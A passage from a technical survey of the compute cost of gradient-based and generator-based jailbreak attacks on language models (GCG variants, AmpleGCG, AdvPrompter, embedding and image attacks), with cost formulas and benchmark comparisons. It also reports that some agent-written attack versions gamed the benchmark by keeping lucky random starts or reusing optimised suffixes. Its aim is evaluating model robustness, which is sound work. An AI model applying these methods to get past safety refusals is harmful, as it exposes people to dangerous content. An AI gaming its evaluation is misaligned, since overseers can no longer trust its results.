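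On Llama-2-7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81, a 33-fold speed-up, and Soft-GCG also had the higher success rate. However, the long runs used one suffix per configuration, and success was judged using refusal phrases. GBDA uses the same formula but did much worse than GCG in Geisler and colleagues' test, so the cooling schedule would have to make a large difference to explain Soft-GCG's results.

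Soft-GCG did worse on larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, its success rate was 58% at 1 billion parameters, 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. It scored 100% on the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, but that model had become incoherent, and its gibberish counted as success because it contained no refusal phrases. Cakar and colleagues point out that Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder. But all the models share that vocabulary, so it can't by itself explain why the attack did worse on the larger ones.

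The same paper also tries a different goal for the search. Earlier research had found that a model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests along a particular direction, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. Cakar and colleagues replaced the attack loss with the squared size of the activations along that direction:

(h · d / ‖d‖)²

where h is the model's internal state at one layer and token, and d is the refusal direction. One version averages this over all layers and tokens. They ran it with ordinary GCG, not Soft-GCG, so a step costs about as much as before and any saving has to come from needing fewer steps.

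After 200 steps, the averaged version succeeded on 91% of new requests by the phrase rule, compared with 76% for standard GCG. But by the same rule, 39% of requests succeeded with no suffix. By the HarmBench judge, the new method succeeded on 1% and GCG on none, and no version of the new loss exceeded 9% with either judge model. Removing the direction inside the model, by contrast, succeeded on 62% by the HarmBench judge. The suffixes apparently suppressed the usual wording of a refusal without producing harmful answers, so the experiment gives little evidence of an attack that needs less compute. Soft-GCG's scores should be read with the same caution.

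Akar found a similar pattern when searching for suffixes that imitate a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The suffixes made models answer in German almost as reliably as the vector did. In the refusal tests, the suffixes led models to avoid the listed refusal phrases, but were only partly successful according to the HarmBench judge. Akar also optimised embeddings without rounding them to tokens, to estimate how well any suffix could match the vector.

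### Attacks that stop at embeddings

The search is easy when the vectors don't have to be rounded to tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) put arbitrary vectors after the request and repeatedly adjusted them with the sign-based update described earlier. The model began the target reply after nine steps on average. At three forward passes per step, that is 27 passes, or about 0.4 seconds under the earlier assumptions. A full GCG run takes about 9,500 times as much compute.

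The attack's success rate on Llama-2 was 68.5% when only the reply at the first step that triggered the target counted, and 100% when any reply during the search could count. When Biswas and colleagues rounded each vector to the nearest real token, the attack succeeded on 6% of their requests for Llama-2. The two tests used different judges and requests, but rounding probably accounts for much of the gap.

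These vectors are useless in a chat window, because the service looks up the embeddings from the text the user types. Someone who runs an open model can insert them directly, but can also retrain the model. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2. One set of vectors, optimised on 130 requests, succeeded on 93.6% of the other requests after 90 steps, while retraining succeeded on 88.8% after 50 steps and used four times as much memory.

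Researchers benefit most from how little compute these attacks need, because they can run them thousands of times while training a model to resist them. The attacks can also test whether a model has really forgotten something. Schwinn and colleagues asked 55 questions about Harry Potter to a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the books. It answered 3.6% correctly without an attack and 30.9% with an embedding attack, compared with 34.5% for the original model. However, the attack got credit if any of many replies was right, while the original model had one try. Sampling 100 replies per question without an attack recovered 27.8%.

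### Image tokens

Images seem to offer a way around the rounding problem in models that don't convert them into tokens, since an attacker can change pixels almost continuously and upload the result. Some multimodal models do convert them. Chameleon, a family of open models from Meta, represents each image as 1,024 tokens, and the conversion has no useful gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to approximate the conversion smoothly, then sent gradients through it to the pixels.

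On 80 harmful requests to Chameleon-7B, the best images succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% for text from GCG. Both attacks took around 100 steps. Rando and colleagues estimate that the image attack used 400,000 units of compute and GCG used 1,060,000, where one unit is a forward pass over one token and a backward pass counts as three. The image attack therefore used a little over a third as much compute as GCG, although it optimised about 50 times as many tokens.

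This count includes only the tokens the attacker controls. GCG also has to process the request and the target string for each of its 512 candidates, and caching can't help much because the adversarial text came before the request. If the rest of the input is 80 tokens long, GCG's total rises to about 5.2 million units and the image attack's to about 440,000, a ratio of nearly 12.

However, the 71.3% success rate comes from runs where the model read the image through the approximate network. With the real conversion restored, success fell to 47.5%, below GCG's rate. For a second version of the network, which produced embeddings directly instead of weights over tokens, success fell from 70% to zero.

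## Paying once for many prompts: universal suffixes and trained generators

An attacker can run one large search in advance and reuse the result instead of starting a new search for every request. In the earlier formula for GCG's compute, this raises m, the number of prompts on which a finished suffix works.

### One suffix for many requests

Like BEAST, GCG searches for a universal suffix by minimising the attack loss summed over n training requests, each with its own target string. GCG adds up the gradients from all n requests to make its shortlist, then scores each candidate on every request, so a step takes n times as much compute as it would for one request.

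Suffixes optimised for one request often work on a few others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 such suffixes with GCG on Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests.

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) compared searching for a separate suffix for each request with searching for one universal suffix, using Llama-2-7B. Separate searches for 100 requests took 122 hours on one Nvidia A100 and succeeded on one request. A universal search took six hours, and its suffix worked on 39. The comparison favors the universal search, because Liao and Sun deliberately included 56 requests on which separate searches had already failed.

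*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) reports much lower success rates for universal GCG. A single suffix worked on 36.7% of new requests for Vicuna-7B but only 1% for Llama-2-7B. The gap between that 1% and the 39% reported elsewhere for Llama-2-7B suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the settings and the choice of requests.

### Starting from an old suffix

A suffix that fails on a new request can still be a good starting point for another search. Such warm starts greatly improved both I-GCG and the random search with a template.

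*Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes a warm start that doesn't require an earlier successful attack. The first stage of the search optimizes a suffix only to make the first token of the target likely. The second stage starts from that suffix and optimizes for the whole target. On Llama-2, this search reached its best success rate within 300 steps, while ordinary universal GCG still had a lower success rate after 500.

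A warm start can also come from another version of the target. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes Checkpoint-GCG, which attacks a defended model by starting from suffixes that worked on versions saved during the defence's training. Only someone with access to those versions, usually the developer, can do this.

### AmpleGCG

GCG discards nearly all the suffixes it evaluates. Liao and Sun found that the suffix with the lowest loss can fail because the first word of the target is still unlikely, while many suffixes with higher losses work. Testing every candidate from the search raised the success rate on 30 requests for Llama-2-7B from 20% to 77%. The requests they broke had about 12,000 working suffixes each, on average.

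They used these leftover suffixes to train a generator, a language model that writes new ones. They ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests and kept the 318 that had working suffixes for both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. For each request they took up to 200 suffixes from across the range of losses, since suffixes from the same step differ by only a token or two. This gave 58,111 pairs for Llama-2, each containing a request and a suffix that worked for that request. They then trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to write the suffix when given the request.

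The finished generator, AmpleGCG, writes 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. At least one suffix worked for 83% of the 100 test requests with 50 suffixes per request, 93% with 100 and 99% with 200. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 questions about other kinds of harm, the success rate was 90% with 100 suffixes and 99% with 200.

Much of this success comes from making many attempts. Liao and Sun saved 257 suffixes during the six-hour universal search, and by trying them all they succeeded on 94% of the test requests and 80% of the MaliciousInstruct questions.

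The generator worked less well on models other than the one whose suffixes it was trained on. With 100 suffixes, the version trained on Llama-2's suffixes succeeded on 87% of requests to Mistral-7B and 57% of requests to Vicuna-7B. A version trained on Vicuna's suffixes never succeeded on Llama-2.

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a successor generator on about 100 times as many suffixes, selected with a stricter judge. They also counted an attack as successful only if two judges agreed, which lowered the original generator's success rate with 100 suffixes from 93% to 81%. The successor reached 90% by the same standard. On MaliciousInstruct, it reached 96%, compared with 79% for the original.

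### AdvPrompter

AmpleGCG's training data comes from a search that finishes before the training begins. Paulus and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. For each training request, a beam search builds a suffix one token at a time. The generator proposes the next tokens, and the search favours those that lower the attack loss and keep the text readable.
2. The generator trains on the best suffixes found so far, then returns to the first step.

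The search resembles BEAST's, except that the candidate tokens come from the generator instead of the target model. As the generator improves, it proposes better tokens, so the search finds better suffixes for the next round of training. The method needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients.

Paulus and colleagues trained their generator on 312 AdvBench requests in ten passes, running one search per request in each pass. With their settings, a search evaluates about 5,600 candidates, so training evaluates about 17.5 million, roughly the number in 68 full runs of GCG. Training took 16.2 hours on two A100s for targets with 7 billion parameters and 20.1 hours for targets with 13 billion. The trained generator wrote a suffix in one to two seconds.

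These are the success rates on 104 requests that the generator had not seen, judged by refusal phrases:

| Target | One suffix | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, generator first trained on suffixes for Vicuna-13B | 12.5% | 46.1% |

On Vicuna-7B, a stricter judge lowered the best-of-ten score to 72.8%. In the last row, a warm start again helped a great deal on a resistant model. A generator trained against Vicuna-13B also beat the universal suffixes on most models it was not trained against, but Llama-2 remained hard to break.

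### Smaller generators, and no training at all

*SALSA* (Rajput and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller generator that doesn't read the request. The generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training suffix into a list of numbers and reconstruct the suffix from them. It then produces new suffixes by decoding random numbers. *SALSA* trains it on 1,686 suffixes that GCG found on three small open models, taken from Ben-Tov and colleagues' public collection.

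SALSA generates 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, but most of them are weak. On Llama-2-13B, a single suffix succeeded on 5% of requests, at least one of 25 succeeded on 73%, and at least one of 100 succeeded on 96%. These results look much like those of independent attempts with a 5% chance each, which would give 72% for 25 attempts and 99% for 100.

Rajput and colleagues also report 100% success on three newer open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B. They don't report how often these models answered the same requests without a suffix, so we can't tell how much the suffixes contributed. False alarms also add up over 100 replies. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed 63% of the time. False alarms probably don't explain most of the successes, though, because people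 rated 20 of the flagged replies from an older model an average of 4.26 out of 5 for harmfulness.

A more useful test compared the generator with its own training data. On GPT-4o, 100 suffixes taken directly from that data succeeded on 32% of requests, and 100 generated ones succeeded on 45%. The margins of error overlap, so the generator may add something, but the training suffixes alone provided most of the benefit.

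*LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) skips the training. An ordinary small model such as GPT-2 writes many continuations of the request, and the attacker tries them all. This succeeded on up to 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B, about as many as AdvPrompter. Paulus and colleagues had also noticed that an untrained Llama-2 model did better the more suffixes it wrote. At least on a weakly protected model, much of the success credited to training seems to come from repeated attempts.

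### When a generator pays off

Suppose training costs C, the finished generator needs time t_g per request, and a separate search needs t_s. For n requests, the generator costs C + n·t_g in total and the searches cost n·t_s. The two are equal when

n = C / (t_s − t_g)

Training AdvPrompter took 16.2 hours on two GPUs, so C = 32.4 GPU-hours, or 1,944 GPU-minutes. Paulus and colleagues' separate searches took 20.6 to 22.9 minutes each, depending on the method. If each search used one GPU, subtracting the generator's 1.5 seconds per request from the lower figure gives a break-even point of n = 1,944 / 20.575, or about 95 requests.

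AmpleGCG's 445 searches took about 543 GPU-hours, at a rate of 122 GPU-hours per 100 requests. The generator saves one such search for each new request, so it has to serve about 445 new requests to save as much compute as those searches used.

| Paid for once | One-time cost | Separate search it replaces | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal GCG suffix (Paulus and colleagues) | 5.6 hours | 20.6 minutes | about 16 requests |
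| AdvPrompter | 32.4 hours | 20.6 minutes | about 95 |
| AdvPrompter | 32.4 hours | 1 minute (BEAST) | about 2,000 |
| AmpleGCG | 543 hours | 73 minutes | about 445 |
| AmpleGCG | 543 hours | 1 minute (BEAST) | about 35,000 |

The rows for BEAST are approximate because its one-minute runtime was measured on a different GPU. Even so, they show that a generator is much harder to justify when searches are faster.

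The AmpleGCG figures are too low because they omit the testing of candidate suffixes and the final training, for which Liao and Sun give no time. Each search produced about 192,000 candidates. Generating a 100-token reply to every one takes 2.7 × 10^17 FLOPs in total, or about 45 minutes at the rate assumed earlier. Including those replies raises the break-even against GCG to about 720 requests.

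The formula also assumes that both methods succeed equally often. On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's first suffix worked on 33.4% of new requests, while a separate GCG search for each request worked on 99.1%. When the methods are compared per success, the break-even rises from 95 requests to about 280, or to about 108 if the attacker tries ten AdvPrompter suffixes per request.

### What the seconds per prompt leave out

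In its 2024 abstract, *AdvPrompter* claimed a speed-up of about 800 times, which is roughly 20 minutes divided by 1.5 seconds and excludes training time. The abstract of the conference version (Paulus and colleagues, 2025) no longer gives the ratio. Beetham and colleagues include training time, so in their comparison AdvPrompter needs hours to produce its first prompt.

SALSA's figure of 0.041 seconds leaves out even more, starting with the roughly 1,400 GCG searches that Ben-Tov and colleagues ran to build its collection of suffixes. At the six minutes per search that Rajput and colleagues measured on Llama-2-13B, those would take about 140 hours, though searches on the smaller models probably took less time. The figure also excludes the time spent trying the suffixes on the target. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about five seconds to try 100 suffixes if it reads 100 tokens and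 writes 100 for each. Adding that time to both methods reduces SALSA's speed advantage over AmpleGCG-Plus from 85-fold to less than twofold.

Boreiko and colleagues object to ready-made suffixes and templates partly because using them hides the work of making them. They also argue that developers will probably patch them in newer models. Liao and Sun similarly argue that a developer can easily block a universal suffix once it leaks.

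A generator is harder to block with a list of known suffixes because it keeps producing new ones. None of AmpleGCG's suffixes appeared among the 192,000 that the search produced for each request. But a developer can also retrain the model. Kumar and colleagues tried their generator on a version of Llama-2-7B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. With 200 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and on 10 of the 520 in the full AdvBench set. An attacker may have to repeat the search and training whenever the target changes, and comes out ahead only by reaching the break-even point before then.

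The calculation is more favourable for people who test models. A developer decides when its own model changes and may need thousands of attacks on the same version. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial prompts per model to use as safety training data. Searching for each prompt separately, at 20.6 minutes each, would take 687 GPU-hours. Training AdvPrompter and generating the prompts takes about 33 GPU-hours, about 95% less.

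The saving is worthwhile only if the generator finds the weaknesses that matter. On Llama-2-7B, AdvPrompter without a warm start succeeded on 7.7% of new requests with ten suffixes per request, while GCG, run separately on each request, succeeded on 23.7% of the requests it attacked. A tester who relied on that generator alone would have overestimated the model's resistance.

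## Which methods win when all get the same compute

The inventors of the faster methods measured most of the speed-ups described so far, and they also chose the test requests, the rivals' settings and the stopping rules. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison more even by using AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers, then running them all on the same requests with the same judge model. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were within 5.7 points of the published ones on average. But each attack kept its own default settings, so an attack that samples many prompts and keeps the best one competed with attacks that write a single prompt.

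### Thirty-three methods on one budget

*Claudini* contains the broadest comparison at equal compute. It tested the 33 published methods it uses as baselines for its AI agents' designs on five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each run got 10^17 FLOPs, or about 17 GPU-minutes at the rate assumed earlier. The method had to find a 15-token suffix that made the model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained no request, and each run was scored by its attack loss, so the test needed no judge.

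The formula in the paper sums the loss over the ten tokens, but the published algorithms average it, and the reported values make sense only as averages. A model that gave each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens equal probability would have an average loss of 10.4 per token and a total of 104. If ℓ is the average loss, the typical probability of each target token is exp(−ℓ).

| Method | Average loss over five models | Typical probability of each target token |
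|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 1 in 31 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 1 in 47 |
| MC-GCG (several swaps at once) | 3.88 | 1 in 48 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | 1 in 60 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 1 in 84 |
| Projected gradient descent | 4.44 | 1 in 85 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 1 in 87 |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 1 in 180 |
| Mask-GCG | 5.62 | 1 in 280 |
| Haize Labs' accelerated GCG | 6.43 | 1 in 620 |
| Faster-GCG | 10.83 | 1 in 50,000 |
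| BEAST | 13.58 | 1 in 790,000 |

Two different methods are called I-GCG. The one from Jia and colleagues, which combines several swaps, appears in this test as MC-GCG. The I-GCG in the top row is by other researchers and changes how the gradient is computed. Each layer of a model adds a correction to the signal passing through it, and this method gives less weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the corrections. I-GCG-LSGM, a variant that makes only this change, was the strongest baseline, with a loss of 3.23.

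Few of the claimed advantages over GCG hold up well when all methods get the same compute. Momentum and combined swaps still do modestly better than GCG. Probe sampling does too, but 4.10 against 4.43 is a small gain for a method with a claimed 3.5-fold speed-up. Projected gradient descent only matches GCG, even though its steps take much less compute. MAGIC, Mask-GCG and the accelerated version of GCG do worse than GCG itself, which they were meant to improve.

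Small gaps in this table may be noise. GCG's loss on Qwen-2.5-7B has a standard deviation of 1.9, almost six times the gap between GCG and probe sampling. A method's rank can also depend on its result on a single model. Mask-GCG had a loss of 12.34 on Gemma-7B, but on the other four models it averaged 3.94, better than GCG's 4.28. ADC had a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B but 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

Faster-GCG's result is the hardest to explain. Li and colleagues reported that it matched GCG's success rate with an eighth of the evaluations and did slightly better at equal batch size. In this comparison, it did worse than GCG on all five models. Its fixed distance penalty and strong bias toward top-ranked tokens may work for targets like "Sure, here is", which a model is already fairly likely to produce, but fail on random ones. The reimplementation could also contain a mistake. Either way, the sevenfold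 speedup doesn't seem to hold generally.

BEAST failed at this task. Its average loss over these five models was 13.58, worse than the loss of about 11.8 from giving every token the same probability. This is consistent with BEAST's restriction to tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which should hurt most with unnatural targets. Its suffixes were also limited to 15 tokens, compared with 40 in the original experiments, although it could restart the search until the compute ran out.

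Random targets cleanly test how well a method searches, but they take away what some methods rely on. For example, the researchers removed the hand-written template and the ready-made starting suffixes from Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. They also switched off the pruning in Mask-GCG because all suffixes had to be the same length. They warn that a method that ranks poorly here isn't necessarily a weak attack.

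The budget is also too large to test one-minute attacks. Because the inputs are so short, 10^17 FLOPs is enough for much of a standard GCG run. If the chat formatting adds 20 tokens to the suffix and target, GCG can complete about 310 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 18 in one GPU-minute. A method that improves quickly and then stalls could be ahead after one GPU-minute but far behind when the budget runs out at about 17.

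### Better settings and agent-designed attacks

Comparisons usually run each method at its default settings, which may be poor. *Claudini* used an automatic search to tune the settings of 25 methods, with 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. This lowered plain GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about level with the best untuned method. GCG improved on all five models even though the tuning used only one. Better settings therefore helped more than almost any of the published changes to the algorithm, and a new method that beats only untuned GCG may have no real advantage.

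Tuning a method on one model can also make it worse overall. Tuning lowered ADC's loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89, and the average over all five models rose from 4.47 to 6.03. The lowest average for any tuned method was 2.51.

The AI agents got the average down to 1.85, or a probability of about one in six per token. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly read the code and results of earlier methods, wrote a new search algorithm, tested it on the fixed budget and used the result to plan the next version. It ran 100 experiments, switching from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress slowed. By the sixth, it had beaten the best result of the automatic tuning.

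The agent had three models to learn from and the automatic tuning had one, which may explain part of the agent's lead. But the agent's best method also had losses below 1 on the two models that neither had used. The agent-designed methods did poorly on Llama-2-7B, where their losses were still above 4, no better than untuned GCG (4.15) and clearly worse than tuned GCG (3.05).

The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' designs. The agents mostly combined parts of existing attacks and adjusted the settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently combined ADC with the gradient change from I-GCG. The agents also depended heavily on earlier work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG, its best loss during development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 6.03 and 1.06.

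Some agent-written versions in a separate set of runs lowered their loss unfairly, either by trying many random starting points and keeping a lucky one, or by starting from a suffix that an earlier run had optimised. The compute used to find that suffix didn't count against the budget. The researchers left these versions out when choosing the best methods.

Designing an attack this way, like training a suffix generator, only has to be done once. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments take about 32 hours. Each run used five GPUs, so this takes at most 160 GPU-hours, plus a subscription to the agent. The resulting algorithm can be used on any open model, whereas a generator is tied more closely to the models it was trained on.

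Against two models hardened against attack, the best agent-designed methods also succeeded more often than any of the existing methods tested.

### How much compute it takes to break half the requests

A low loss on random strings doesn't show how much compute an attacker needs to get a harmful answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured this with what they call a risk-compute curve. For each number of steps λ, the curve plots two quantities:

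- R(λ), the risk, is the share of requests that the attack breaks within λ steps.
- C(λ) is the average compute spent per request by then. A request adds nothing more once the attack on it has succeeded.

The compute to 50% risk is C(λ) at the first λ for which R(λ) is at least 50%. If the attack never succeeds on half the requests within its allowed steps, the value is infinite.

Suppose an attack on ten requests takes 10 TFLOPs per request at each step, where one TFLOP is 10^12 FLOPs. The first step breaks two requests, so R(1) = 20% and C(1) = 10. The second step runs only on the other eight, which adds an average of 8 TFLOPs, and breaks three more. Now R(2) = 50% and C(2) = 18, so the compute to 50% risk is 18 TFLOPs. This is an average over all ten requests. The attack used 180 TFLOPs in total, or 36 for each request it broke.

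Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They compared GCG with PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, and with a template attack that randomly picks one of eight ready-made framings at each step. Each attack ran for at most ten steps and stopped as soon as a judge model flagged a reply as harmful.

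The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, followed by the share of HarmBench requests broken within ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before safety training | 59, 100% | 11, 100% | 9, 100% |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | never, 31% | never, 42% | 52, 50% |
| Tulu3-8B-DPO | 521, 52% | 80, 75% | 41, 67% |
| Tulu3-8B-RLVR | 504, 54% | 72, 79% | 26, 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20, 99% | 16, 99% | 8, 99% |
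| Qwen2.5-3B | 174, 81% | 34, 97% | 13, 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400, 73% | 39, 97% | 23, 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never, 36% | 31, 98% | 21, 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189, 67% | 45, 75% | 25, 83% |

Templates needed the least compute on every model. On Tulu3-RLVR, GCG took 504 TFLOPs to break half the requests, nearly 20 times the 26 TFLOPs that templates took. Templates also broke far more requests in total. The compute figures don't include the work of writing the templates.

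GCG is at a disadvantage in this test because ten steps is very little for it, so "never" in the table means only that ten steps were not enough. The test covers the low-compute end of the scale, where *Claudini* has no data, but it includes neither BEAST nor any of the faster versions of GCG.

The absolute amounts of compute that Ehghaghi and colleagues report look too low. With the text lengths they give, one template step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take about 36 TFLOPs, including the judge. Yet they report that templates reached 50% risk on the untrained Tulu3 model at 9 TFLOPs, which is less than one step. The figures for GCG and PAIR also seem too low by a factor of about four, so the ratios between attacks are more trustworthy than the amounts. Even four times the reported 504 TFLOPs is only about 20 seconds of GPU time at the rate assumed earlier.

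The judge is another source of error. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR rewrote a request about illegal downloads into a question about sharing open-source software. The model gave a harmless answer, and the judge counted it as a success. The judge receives the rewritten prompt but not the original request, so it can't detect that the subject has changed. Mistakes like this make PAIR look more efficient than it is.

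### What model size and training change

GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on Qwen2.5-7B as on Qwen2.5-0.5B, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but hardly better protected against templates.

Much of that difference comes from how compute is counted, though the larger model is harder to break with both attacks. By their formula, a GCG step takes about five times as much compute on the larger model, so the 20-fold rise means about four times as many steps. A template step takes only about 10% more, because most of that compute goes to the judge, which stays the same size, so the 2.8-fold rise means about 2.5 times as many steps. If the judge's compute were left out, the increases would be nearly 60-fold for GCG and nearly 40-fold for templates.

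Tulu3 was most resistant to all three attacks after SFT, the first stage of its training, which teaches the model to imitate example replies. Its developers also released versions from the two later stages. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and RLVR then rewards it for answers that a program can check. Templates needed half as much compute to reach 50% risk against the RLVR version as against the SFT version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later stages trade away some of the refusals learned earlier, but they didn't test this.

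Safety training made one model easier to attack with GCG. The attack succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 67% of requests to Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training, which reached 50% risk at 189 TFLOPs. Results were similar on JailbreakBench (28% and 63%). The training did help against PAIR, which succeeded on 75% of requests instead of 98%, and helped slightly against templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the extra training used attacks written in ordinary language, so it may not have prepared the model for GCG's odd strings; this would explain why the model didn't improve against GCG, but not why it got worse.

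The protection from safety training also varied by subject. On the safety-trained model, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk in the most resistant category of HarmBench requests as in the least resistant one. In some categories, templates gained more successes per unit of compute on the safety-trained model than on the original.

A single threshold can hide differences between attacks. On Tulu3-SFT, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% risk, so the compute needed to reach it is counted as infinite for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also report the average risk gained per TFLOP, which was seven times higher for PAIR than for GCG.

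They also tried to save compute by running GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B and sending the finished prompts to Qwen3-8B. The success rate on the larger model rose over the first few steps, then leveled off at 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench. They conclude that more compute wouldn't help, but a plateau within ten steps is weak evidence about a 500-step search.

### Requiring the text to look plausible

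An attack that uses little compute may still be useless if its prompts are easy to recognise as gibberish, so Boreiko and colleagues also limit how unusual the text can be. Their threat model, which states what the attacker is allowed to do, consists of this limit, a safety-minded system prompt and a count of the FLOPs spent.

They measure how unusual a text is with an n-gram model, which is a table of how often short sequences of tokens occur. Theirs counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. For each window of eight tokens, w₁ to w₈, it computes the perplexity

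PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7)

where P(w₂ | w₁) is the estimated probability that w₂ follows w₁. Pairs that never occur in the data still get a very small probability. A prompt is allowed only if every window stays below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

The limit is generous. If six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the window passes. With two one-in-a-billion pairs, the perplexity rises to about 52,000 and the window fails.

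A table of counts gives one standard for attacks on every model, and a researcher can look up which pairs made a prompt unusual. Perplexity from a language model would be a more sensitive measure, but it would differ between target models, so attacks on them would face different limits.

When Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to this limit, the average success rate over their ten models fell by seven points to 82% for random search with a template and by four points to 24% for GCG, and stayed at 10% for BEAST. BEAST's more natural text therefore didn't make up for its weaker search. Random search also needed little compute without the limit. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, it succeeded 90% of the time with a median of 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPs, or just under six GPU-minutes. However, the attacks had different stopping rules, so they didn't all use the same amount of compute.

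These tests also show that a model's resistance depends on the attack. Without the limit on unusual text, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 10% of those to the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Random search with a template succeeded more often on the newer model (97%) than on the older one (82%).

### Counting calls to the target

FLOPs are hard to count when the target is a closed model, because outsiders don't know its size. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every black-box attack the same number of calls to the target instead. Each reply counts as one call, even a refusal. The paper argues that every black-box attack has to make these calls, that anyone can count them, and that they are often what limits a real attacker, since a service can slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious prompts.

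In a comparison of 11 attacks using HarmBench requests, the ranking depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led, 96% to 91.5%.

Simple attacks did well on average across five models. A set of eight fixed templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests and Best-of-N on 81.3%, while PAIR reached 60.8% in up to 100 calls. ReNeLLM did best, succeeding on 98.7% with an average of 3.9 calls, but it has a second model rewrite the request, often several times, before it sends anything to the target. In another test with at most 20 target calls, ReNeLLM averaged 18.7 calls to its second model per request, and TAP averaged 49.6. He et al. report these calls separately because they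 don't count toward that limit.

Counting calls has a loophole, as counting FLOPs does. Someone who searches for a week on an open model and then sends one finished prompt makes only one call. He et al. also acknowledge that the count leaves out the length of the prompts, the price of the service and the work of writing templates.

### Choosing a measure

The most informative way to compare search algorithms is by their loss on fixed strings at equal FLOPs. This measure needs no judge, and no method can benefit from a good template. The comparison should tune every method with the same effort, since GCG outperformed most of its supposed improvements once it was tuned, and it should report results at several compute budgets instead of one.

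To measure how well a model resists attack, a developer needs to test it with real requests. A risk-compute curve is more useful than a single success rate because it also shows how quickly the attacks succeed. The developer should run several kinds of attack, since a model that does well against GCG may do badly against templates. Listing the judge's compute separately would also help, because a real attacker may read the replies instead of using a judge.

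For a closed model behind a paid service, calls are a better unit than compute because the provider can see and limit them, but cannot tell how much computing the attacker did beforehand. If the attacker is likely to prepare prompts on open models, a comparison should report both the search compute and the number of calls, since either number alone can be made very small.

Neither of the two main tests checked the claim that started this line of research, that BEAST can break a model in one GPU-minute. *Claudini* gave each method 17 times that much compute and used targets that don't suit BEAST, while Ehghaghi and colleagues left BEAST out. A direct test would run BEAST, tuned GCG and a relaxed search such as ADC on the same harmful requests to current models, giving each method 6 × 10^15 FLOPs. The results so far suggest BEAST would do well only on models with weak safety training.

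## What a minute of computing buys against a deployed model

One minute on a single GPU is enough to break some weakly protected models that attackers run on their own hardware. The success of an attack on a model that a company offers to the public depends mainly on whether the attacker can also get the model's weights.

### When the weights are public

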